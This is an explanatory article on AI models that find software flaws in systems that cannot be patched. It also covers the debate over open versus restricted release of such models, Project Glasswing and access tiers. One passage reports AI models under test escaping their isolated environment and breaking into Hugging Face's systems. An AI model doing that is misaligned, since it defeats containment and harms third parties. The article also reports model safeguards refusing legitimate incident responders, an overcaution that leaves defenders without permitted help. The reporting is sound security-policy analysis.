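# AI vulnerability discovery in systems that cannot be patched

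## Why some systems cannot be patched, and how AI finds flaws in them

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software and hardware that let someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies have done this work for decades, mostly by hand. AI models now do a growing share of it, faster and at a falling price. When someone finds a flaw in most software, the maker corrects the code and users install the correction. Many systems cannot be fixed this way. Hospital devices, factory controllers, programs on a blockchain and routers from companies that closed years ago may keep a known flaw for as long as they are in use. People who work on AI and security disagree about who should have bug-finding AI, since it could be used against such systems, and about what someone who finds a flaw should publish.

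### Flaws, exploits, patches and identifiers

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a public catalogue of known flaws. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. This means an outsider can read what should be private, alter what should stay fixed, or stop the system from working. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A flaw may sit in a program for decades before anyone builds an exploit for it, and for many flaws nobody ever does.

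A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) counts patches, updates and upgrades as the only responses that remove a flaw completely and keep the product's functions intact. Switching off the faulty feature also works, but the product loses that feature. A firewall or an insurance policy leaves the flaw in place.

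Each publicly catalogued flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-1633, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4 to 6.9 is medium, 7 to 8.9 is high, and 9 or more is critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. The base score, which is the part NVD has supplied, covers only the flaw's innate characteristics, so it is the same whether a patch is available or will never exist.

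The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs NVD, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier. Its staff added details to almost 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. Since April 2026, as NIST (2026) announced, they analyse only entries that meet criteria for widespread impact, and no longer routinely add their own score. The other entries stay in the database, marked as lowest priority. A flaw in an obscure controller could easily be among these, although anyone can write to NIST and ask for an analysis.

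### The path of a fix

A fix starts when somebody tells the maker about a flaw. The maker's engineers find and correct the faulty code. They then rebuild the product by turning the corrected code into the machine instructions that the device runs, often once for each model and version still in use. They test that the flaw is gone and that nothing else has broken. In regulated fields, an outside body may have to certify the result.

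After that the work passes to the owner. Souppaya and Scarfone divide it into obtaining the patch, checking that it is genuine, testing it, installing it, restarting anything that needs it, and confirming that the patch took effect. Someone should also keep checking afterwards, because restoring a backup can bring the old version back unnoticed. A patch can change existing security settings and open a new hole while closing the old one, or it can stop other software working, so that the owner has to remove it. Careful organisations therefore try a patch on a few machines first. In an emergency they can cut that trial to hours or even minutes, but a company's full patch cycle typically runs 30 to 60 days, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in 2026 by CERT-EU, the security team that serves the EU's institutions.

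### Six ways for a fix to fail

Some code cannot be changed at all. A smart contract on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, is a program that holds or moves assets by fixed rules, and nobody can edit it once it is in place. Users want this because it prevents developers from rewriting the rules after taking their money. But it can also make a vulnerable contract impossible to repair, according to Ethereum's documentation page *Upgrading smart contracts*. Code in a chip's read-only memory is also fixed. In a 2019 note for the CERT Coordination Center, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion described a flaw in the start-up code of several generations of Apple's mobile processors. Firmware updates cannot change that code because it is stored in read-only memory, so the only sure remedy was to use a different device.

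In other cases the code could be changed, but nobody is left to change it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 in a Synectix adapter that connects older industrial machinery to modern networks. Synectix is no longer in business, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass in end of life Synectix LAN 232 TRIO*, so it will not issue a fix. More often the maker still exists but has stopped work on the product. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) treats a device as unsupported once its manufacturer neither monitors it for defects nor issues patches, and warns that state-backed attackers use such devices to get into networks. CISA has ordered US federal agencies to replace unsupported equipment at the edge of their networks within 12 to 18 months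 (Paganini, 2026, *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*), but the order does not cover private owners.

Certification can delay a patch that already exists. Lee (2026) points out in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that medical equipment, building management systems and chemical plant controls are often approved to run only with a defined set of software. A hospital that updates such a device on its own may void the warranty and lose the maker's support. Souppaya and Scarfone describe an organisation that must use federally validated encryption components, but the upgraded software contains some that have not yet been validated. The organisation must either keep the version with the known flaw or breach its obligations.

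Pumps, turbines and production lines run continuously under the control of operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes, so it is hard to restart those computers for an update. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the vendor and the user must both test an update thoroughly, the owner often has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation as well. OT equipment also lasts 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for ordinary IT, so much of it runs on operating systems that their vendors no longer support.

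A fix may have to pass through a chain of firms, any of which can fail to pass it on. In 2019 researchers disclosed URGENT/11, a set of flaws in IPnet, a component that lets computers communicate over a network. Several operating systems included IPnet, and many medical and industrial devices used those operating systems. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, noted that IPnet's original vendor might no longer support it, but that some manufacturers had licences to keep using it without support. In such a case, a fix goes from the component to the operating system, then to the device maker, and then to the hospital. The device maker may not know that its product contains the component.

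Finally, the flaw can be in a standard, so every product that follows the standard correctly has it. Telephone networks route calls and messages using SS7, which engineers designed in the 1970s for a closed group of operators who trusted one another. It has no way to check who is sending an instruction. Modbus, an industrial protocol, was likewise designed for trusted machines on a shared wire. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that repairing a protocol means replacing it. Safer variants of the industrial protocols have been specified, but hardly anyone uses them. Adoption is difficult because both ends of a connection have to change together, and an owner who upgrades alone can no longer communicate with anyone. A weak encryption method poses the same problem, and messages that an eavesdropper recorded under the old method stay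 readable even after everyone has switched.

In practice, these causes often occur together. A fifteen-year-old controller may run an unsupported operating system, contain a third-party networking component, use a protocol with no authentication, and stop for maintenance only twice a year.

### Never, not for years, or not before attackers arrive

"Unpatchable" can mean that no fix will ever come, that a fix will take years, or that a fix exists or soon will but attackers exploit the flaw before the owner installs it. The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine gives rough repair times by layer: hours for software, weeks to months for firmware (the software built into a device), years for protocols, and never for silicon. Owners learn more from why patching fails than from the layer, because the cause shows what could improve their position or make it worse.

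| What blocks the fix | Usual position | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The code is fixed | Never | For contracts, an upgrade route that the developers built in before launch; for chips, only replacement |
| The maker is gone | Never | Another party with the code, the tools and the legal right to repair it |
| Certification | Not for years, or not before attackers arrive | Faster approval helps; the end of the maker's support turns it into never |
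| The equipment cannot stop | Not before attackers arrive | Spare equipment that takes over during an update helps; an operating system that loses support turns it into never |
| Many firms in the chain | Different for each product | Each firm that passes the fix on, or fails to |
| A flawed standard | Not for years | General retirement of the old version; equipment that supports only that version never gets there |

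Smart contracts are the clearest example of an unpatchable system being made patchable. A deployed contract cannot be changed, but developers can split an application into two contracts before launch. The first is fixed, holds the data and receives every request, which it forwards to a second contract that holds the rules. To repair a flaw, developers deploy a new second contract and point the first at it. Users must then once again trust whoever controls the pointer, so many projects add a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a change and making it, which gives users who dislike the change time to leave. *Upgrading smart contracts* notes that the timelock also delays urgent repairs. Attackers may therefore exploit a flaw before the repair takes effect. Where developers built in no upgrade route, they can still launch a corrected contract and try to persuade users to move to it,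 but the old one keeps running for those who stay.

A system can also move the other way, from "not for years" to "never", through neglect alone. Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed* reports on 24 routers, range extenders and similar devices that the security firm NetRise examined. They came from six vendors and had shipped with a wireless flaw known for more than a decade. Thirteen were still supported but had no patch, and seven had reached the end of support without one. Where patches did come, they came on average 9.6 years after the flaw became public. That average can cover only four devices, and NetRise was looking at products already known to have the flaw, so the figure is not an estimate for routers in general. The seven devices that lost support are more instructive, because the industry knew how to fix the flaw while they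 were still supported, yet support ended before they received a patch.

Whether a fix comes "before attackers arrive" depends on the attackers' speed as much as the owner's, so a system can become unpatchable in this sense without changing, merely because attackers got faster. CERT-EU cites an estimate from Google's *M-Trends 2026* that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that attackers typically started before a patch came out. An average owner, who takes 30 to 60 days to patch, could finish just in time in 2018 but is now late from the start. The estimate covers only flaws that somebody exploited, however. For most catalogued flaws, defenders still have days or weeks before exploitation becomes widespread, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

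### How AI finds flaws

In outline, a model reads a program's code and proposes places where there may be a flaw. Automated tools and people then test the proposals and discard those that fail. Someone reports the confirmed flaws, usually privately to the maker, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Proposing possible flaws has become cheap. In August 2025, seven teams in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used automated systems to find 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also disclosed 18 real flaws to the software's maintainers. CERT-EU, which recounts the contest, estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold, so the 2025 price is best treated as an upper limit. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model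 Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws on its own, some in decades-old code.

AI has reduced the work of finding possible flaws more than the work of testing them. Models produce false reports, wrong severity ratings for real flaws, and repairs that cause new problems. The maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of other products, stopped offering rewards for bug reports in January 2026. That April, HackerOne, a company that runs such reward programmes, suspended new submissions to one of its own after AI-generated reports, some genuine and some worthless, overwhelmed the people sorting them. Defenders have to sort every report and properly repair each real flaw, while an attacker avoids most of this work because one working exploit is enough.

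Finding, verifying and patching flaws can therefore each be easy or hard, depending on the system. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan sort systems this way. Flaws in a website built on standard cloud software may be hard to find, but its operators can verify and patch them quickly. In a large distributed system, the hard part is telling a real flaw from a false alarm. Connected appliances and industrial equipment are the worst case, because their flaws are easy to find even without powerful AI, relatively easy to verify, and hard or impossible to patch.

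### What obscurity used to protect

Even if flaws in industrial equipment were always easy to find, few people ever looked for them, which is much of the reason AI makes a difference. Programmers write source code with names and comments that explain it. A compiler turns this into machine instructions and discards most of the explanation, and makers of proprietary products usually ship only the compiled code. Skilled people can work out how a program works from its compiled code, which is called reverse engineering, but this is slow. Even a professional auditor with full access normally covers only part of a program and chooses that part by intuition. A controller that sold a few thousand units in 2009 was protected more by the cost of hiring someone able to reverse engineer it than by its design.

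Obscurity no longer protects these systems once AI can read their code with little effort. In April 2026, Schneier still listed AI's performance on closed-source products as an open question, though in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* he expected that models would soon find flaws from a copy of the shipped product alone. The question was soon answered. The Infosecurity Magazine piece credits Mythos Preview with rebuilding plausible source code from compiled programs and searching it systematically, and OpenAI gave verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model whose listed abilities include reverse engineering. Even a system that seems to run on its own platform will almost certainly contain common libraries and protocols, as Lee observes, so a flaw found in those shared parts may affect it too.

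Obscurity still gives some protection to a program that one company wrote for itself and never distributed, because outsiders have no copy of the code to analyse. Few of the systems discussed here have that protection. A smart contract's compiled code is on a public blockchain, and anyone can buy a second-hand controller.

CERT-EU regards the current surge in discoveries as the clearing of a backlog. For decades makers left flaws in place because looking for them was too expensive, and each one that is now found and fixed is gone for good. This argument is persuasive for a web browser, but it depends on the flaws being fixed, and finding a flaw in a product that has no maker does not remove it. Schneier concludes that if defenders can find flaws in legacy software but cannot reliably patch them, attackers will concentrate on that software. Knowing about a flaw still has some value to an owner,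 who can isolate or replace the device. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how that value compares with the value of the same knowledge to an attacker.

### Access to tools and publication of findings

Two decisions, made by different people, determine who learns of these flaws. A model's developer decides whether to offer it to the public, limit it to a vetted group of defenders, or release its trained parameters for anyone to download. The developer decides this before anyone knows which flaws the model will find, and the decision applies to every product a user might examine with it. Whoever finds a flaw then decides whether to tell the product's maker, its owners, a government agency or the public, and how much to disclose. That decision concerns one flaw in one product, so the finder can consider whether a patch is possible.

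Access to a bug-finding tool and disclosure of its findings can be restricted separately. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, for defensive work only. CERT-EU built its own bug-finding system from models that anyone can use, but reported its findings privately to the people responsible for the software. People who report flaws privately normally expect to publish them once a patch is out. The Synectix adapter had no maker to notify and no patch was coming, and CISA published the flaw.

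## The case for releasing bug-finding AI broadly

Security researchers and people who build open models objected to the limited release of Mythos Preview. The fullest objection came from Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for evaluating AI hacking ability and later co-founded a security company, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that developers should offer their strongest cybersecurity models widely, while watching for abuse and responding quickly to it. It also argues that American companies should release more open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can cut off a customer of a hosted model but cannot control a downloaded copy, so releasing open weights needs a stronger justification than offering hosted access.

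The argument for broad release is that restricting a bug-finding model takes more from the owners of unpatchable equipment than from attackers. On this view, the flaws are already in the equipment, whatever model anyone releases, and capable attackers will find them. The owners are numerous and mostly small, and few will ever be on a developer's list of trusted partners. Proponents mostly have software in general in mind, and some of these steps hold up better than others when there is no patch.

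### The flaws are there already

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, objected in July 2026 to the safeguards around Anthropic's models. A safeguard can make a flaw harder to find, but it doesn't fix the flaw. "The models’ capabilities are not what make them dangerous. The bugs are," she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

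A public bug-finding model does not add flaws to a system, but attackers cannot exploit a flaw that nobody has found. Many flaws in obscure equipment have stayed unknown because reverse engineering takes so much work, and a model that removes this work puts the equipment's owner at greater risk. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that the protection from obscurity is fading anyway, even for old firmware that nobody maintains. That is a good answer if attackers will soon have such tools whatever any one developer decides.

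### Attackers will get the tools anyway

Saxe puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones. Barry puts the gap at 6-7 months for cyber in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Bruce Schneier assumed less than a year, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on a desk.

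Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that limited release gave trusted defenders a head start, though they acknowledge that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Even a few months can matter for ordinary software, because defenders can use the time to patch it. The owner of a device that will never get a patch gains only a few more months in which fewer people can read its code, which is not much if the device will stay in service for another ten years.

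Uren describes a hacker of questionable skill who used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing what the user intends. But the case also suggests that broad access enables attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out, and the claim that capable attackers will find the flaws anyway does not account for those people. The case also fits poorly with Saxe's expectation that attackers will not rely much on closed models because the developers monitor them. Saxe holds that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation by traditional methods, which may be true of intelligence services but does not cover Uren's hacker. A newcomer's one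 working exploit would stay useful longest against equipment with no patch.

Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects to open weights mainly because a developer can try to keep bad actors away from a closed model, but bad actors have access to any downloadable model by default. Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight models can "give attackers more capability in the shadows". He accepts that risk because he fears a world in which models under Chinese control run commands on other countries' servers. In *AI security policy*, a working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) also wants trusted providers to offer open-weight models, though he judges that AI currently favours attackers. Both arguments are about who should supply AI models, and they give the owner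 of an old controller little reason to welcome open-weight ones.

### The owners left off the list

Moussouris wrote that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help "will never qualify for Mythos access, so they will be left behind." Many of the organisations on Anthropic's April list were large vendors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), by David Lie and Schneier, explains why this leaves a gap in fields where unpatchable equipment is common. Language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. Industrial controllers, medical firmware and regional banking software are less familiar, so Mythos probably does worst on them by itself, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Lie and Schneier therefore want control engineers, medical-device specialists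 and academic researchers to have access. They ask for "broader, structured access", independent audits and published performance figures rather than public release, and they say that greater transparency need not mean making such models widely available.

Small owners might not be able to use such a tool even if they had access to it. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that small organisations and local governments may lack the tools, expertise or capacity to respond. A water utility with one technician will not analyse the firmware of its pumps, but a university group or an association of utilities could do so and tell every owner of the same pump. Because a developer could vet a few thousand such specialists without opening the model to everyone, the needs of small owners are a better argument for greatly expanding the list of approved users than for releasing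 the model to everyone.

The best evidence that restricting AI models hinders defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's responders first sent records of the attack to commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to SC Media, they had more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to analyse. Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) calls this "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier", and CEPA's *Cybersecurity* drew much the same lesson.

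Safeguards also interfere with routine work. Moussouris complains that Fable 5, the public and more constrained version of Mythos, passes any request that trips a filter to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that its new filters flag harmless coding and debugging more often. These drawbacks are real, but Hugging Face's staff were reading the traces of an attack rather than looking for flaws in a product, and a developer could exempt vetted responders while keeping the filters for everyone else. Ng accepts that some guardrails are appropriate, and Moussouris wants to remove only those most likely to hinder defenders or raise computing costs.

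### Schneier's doubts about Anthropic's claims

Restricting a model withholds less if public models are nearly as capable, and Schneier has doubted Anthropic's account of its model's lead from the start. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the launch "very much a PR play", but granted that the new models find more complex flaws and write effective exploits without human involvement (Schneier, 2026). He pointed out that Aisle, a security company, had replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper, public models. A commenter under the post objected that, as he understood it, Aisle had told its models exactly where to look, and that such models often report flaws in sound code.

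In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, published on Schneier on Security in May, Schneier wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability to Mythos. He added that Mythos was very expensive to run, so Anthropic was making "a virtue out of necessity" by withholding it. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos's supposed superiority at finding flaws was "just not true", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. A commenter replied that, without those details, Schneier could not yet say the superiority was untrue.

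The commenter has a point, though Anthropic later supplied some evidence for Schneier's side. In June, a report of flaws that Fable 5 had identified prompted the US government to put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for some weeks. According to a passage that *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* quotes, Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The test covered only the flaws in one report, so it gives little evidence about whether weaker models could find harder ones.

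If Schneier is right, restricting Mythos protects the owners of old equipment less than Anthropic suggests. It also harms them less, because a defender who can get the same results from a model already on sale loses little when Anthropic holds another one back. His doubts therefore weaken both the case for restricting Mythos and the case for releasing it. His own advice is mostly about defence. The subtitle of a July essay listed in Schneier (2026), *Essays*, is "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense." His view on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more has changed. In April he thought it was easier for an AI to find and fix a flaw than to find and exploit it. In May he wrote that exploiting seemed easier than fixing, and that "lots of systems aren’t patchable".

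### Lambert on the predictions of disaster

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, criticised the forecasts of catastrophe. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure was "not a tenable equilibrium", though he allowed that hacking might be a red line beyond which releasing open weights becomes "morally grey". On 6 October he went further, writing that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, there would have been more incidents, but "the world would have been more or less fine". He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level and which had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of change.

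Then came "Black October", a run of critical disclosures in widely used software, and a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) relayed a comment that 3% of all critical flaws ever found had been found in a single month, and added, "It is a new world out there." On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to his earlier post. He largely stood by it but was nervous, said he was no cyber expert, and admitted that "fine" undersells what is coming for anyone who had not expected turbulence. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert had written in the earlier post that the true answer would take years.

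Lambert's reassurance applies only weakly to equipment that cannot be patched. He observes that the chaos has so far been limited to "those running large-scale digital products", and such firms can usually ship repairs. He takes comfort in people being good at "muddling through problems and patching immediate concerns", but the owner of a device whose maker has closed can only work around problems, not patch them. Lambert raised this difficulty himself in April, when he asked "What will never get fixed?" and wondered how much the most important software could gain from months of private access to Mythos.

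### Full disclosure without a patch

Moussouris draws on a tradition much older than AI when she writes that "security through obscurity is still not the answer". Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw, to everyone. Its supporters hold that secrecy protects makers from embarrassment but leaves users running the faulty product. In the 1850s the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs, who had picked some of England's most trusted locks, defended open discussion of their weaknesses by arguing that burglars already knew about them. Programmers took up the argument again in the 1990s, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, because software companies were ignoring private reports. In a 2007 essay, Schneier argued on economic grounds that a flaw hurts the customer much more than the company, so the company fixes it when publicity makes neglect expensive.

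Schneier's version of the argument needs a maker who can produce a patch. If the code cannot be changed or the maker has gone, publicity cannot pressure anyone into producing one. If the maker is still in business but has dropped the product, publicity may shame it into offering an exchange or supporting the next model for longer, though longer support helps later buyers more than current owners. Hobbs's version applies better to unpatchable systems, because Victorian locks could not be patched either. A shopkeeper who learned that his lock was weak could buy another or hire a watchman. But this argument holds only if burglars already know about the weakness, and the shopkeeper hears about it and can afford to respond.

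AI has made software flaws harder to keep secret. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the patch was public, though he knew only roughly what it concerned. Secrecy therefore protects owners less, but so does the compromise of warning them in vague terms, since attackers may be able to find the flaw from the warning. If the device can't be patched, that exposure lasts as long as the device is in use, rather than for the short time before a patch arrives.

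Releasing a bug-finding model also differs from full disclosure, in which people tell owners and attackers about a flaw at the same time. Whoever first finds a flaw with a public model can keep it secret.

### What owners and buyers can do instead

Broad release helps defenders mostly by letting them patch bugs, so the main objection to it here is that these systems cannot be patched. Saxe hopes defenders will "find and fix bugs before release", or at least before attackers exploit them. Schneier's best example is Firefox, where Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws and then fixed them permanently. No one can do the same for a controller whose maker no longer exists. Saxe also sees an advantage in defenders' control of the software under attack, but a hospital with an old infusion pump controls only the network around it.

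Supporters can reply that owners without a patch can still isolate the device, replace it or stop buying the product. Much of the neglected security work that Saxe wants defenders to do, such as dividing up a network or taking an administration page off the internet, needs no patch. Schneier and Raghavan, in their essay on Schneier on Security, would put an industrial control system behind "a restrictive and constantly updated firewall". This is sound advice, but an owner can follow it without knowing of any flaw, because a device that will never get another patch needs the firewall anyway. Knowing about a particular flaw can still help an owner with forty old devices decide which to isolate first, or persuade a finance director to pay for a replacement. That is less useful than a patch, and it helps only owners who know what their equipment contains.

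A stronger reply is that buyers can test devices before purchase. A hospital group, or a laboratory it hires, could have a model examine a device before ordering a thousand of them, while the maker still has engineers available and wants the sale. The threat of a lost order can then push the maker to fix flaws, as publicity did in Schneier's 2007 argument. Restricting access to a list of large vendors does the most harm here, because buyers must then rely on what the maker chooses to tell them. Industrial equipment stays in use so long that catching a flaw before installation spares the owner years of exposure. However, later models will find flaws that today's miss, and testing new purchases doesn't protect machines already in use.

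## The case for giving defenders access first

A developer with a strong bug-finding model can also let defenders use it before anyone else, rather than releasing it to everyone or keeping it secret. Policy researchers call this differential access, which means shaping who can use an AI model with strong hacking abilities, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Giving defenders the advantage takes more than keeping attackers away from the model. Defenders also need access to it and the money, staff and suitable tools to use it.

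*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises IAPS's framework for governments. The framework offers developers three approaches that get stricter as the risk rises. A developer promotes access to a weak model for everyone, even by publishing the weights, manages access to a stronger one by checking who its users are, and denies access to the strongest by default, admitting only a handful of defenders. The 2025 report also proposed small coalitions between developers and the organisations that most other software depends on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing eleven months later.

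### What a head start is worth

Suppose defenders get such a model some months before attackers have anything as good. The benefit depends on how many flaws the defenders find, what share they fix in time, and what share of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Multiplying the three gives the number of useful flaws that attackers lose. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have used adds nothing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this point about security research generally. The drawbacks are that defenders outside the scheme have to wait, and the public cannot test the developer's claims about a model it cannot try.

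However good the model is, defenders cannot patch the flaws it finds in an unpatchable system. The argument for giving them access first therefore holds only if owners or users can take some other protective step during the months of early access. An owner might isolate or replace the device, or users might move their money out of a smart contract.

Even where a fix exists, defenders with access to a model are still far from protected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of when to hold back open weights, counts the time between access and protection separately. It observes that a small defender may have a model available but be unable to use it, or the model may write a patch that nobody ships. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which allows time for a treatment but is not itself a treatment.

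### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Its launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners: three cloud and software companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Cisco, NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. They were to use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic expected some of them to test compiled programs without the source code, and the compiled program is often all that survives of an old product. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

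On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing, which had started with roughly 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each must meet security requirements before joining, and that the new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had largely missed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as its own within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, so by its own estimate the project was still reaching well under 1% of them.

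In August, Anthropic gave defenders indirect access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Security companies could build the model into their services, and customers could use it through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Running a scan does not give a customer access to the model for any other purpose, and a person must approve every patch, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, with grants for patching live flaws, automating the work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

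### Applying instead of waiting for an invitation

On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a scheme that anyone with a suitable job can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each loosening the safeguards on the company's strongest models a little further.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
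| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks and exploit development | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, the applicant's security work, login security | Also a record of professional testing, staff background checks and company-controlled devices | Also authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review |
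| Users allowed | No default limit for an organisation | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and by default it retains members' data to look for misuse. Glasswing's existing members go into the top tier. Anthropic thinks most operators of critical infrastructure belong in the lowest tier, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for a higher one. The lowest tier seems reasonable for an owner who needs to find out what is wrong with a device and protect it, since it already covers confirming flaws.

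Approval normally covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent research for bug bounties. An organisation needs a second permission to work for customers. Under one version, the managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only a finished report. A hospital could presumably examine a pump it owns under the ordinary approval. An association of utilities examining one pump for all its members would probably need the second permission, although Anthropic aims to decide such applications in about a week.

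OpenAI took applications for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme from the start, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the programme as a middle way between a closed group and general release. OpenAI verifies the identity of people doing risky work, gives companies a separate route to access, and invites a smaller number of researchers who need fewer restrictions. It later spoke of extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

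In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of a more specialised model for defenders of critical infrastructure. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*, reports that ordinary GPT-5.5, with the programme's looser limits, remained the main choice for reviewing code, sorting flaws and checking patches. OpenAI had nominally reserved a model for operators of essential services within about a month of Glasswing's launch, when Anthropic's named partners were still nearly all technology companies.

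### Withdrawal by government order

Defenders who plan their work around a restricted model need to know that it will stay available. In June 2026 they lost one after three days. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to approved defenders. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models, the Free Press Journal reported. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

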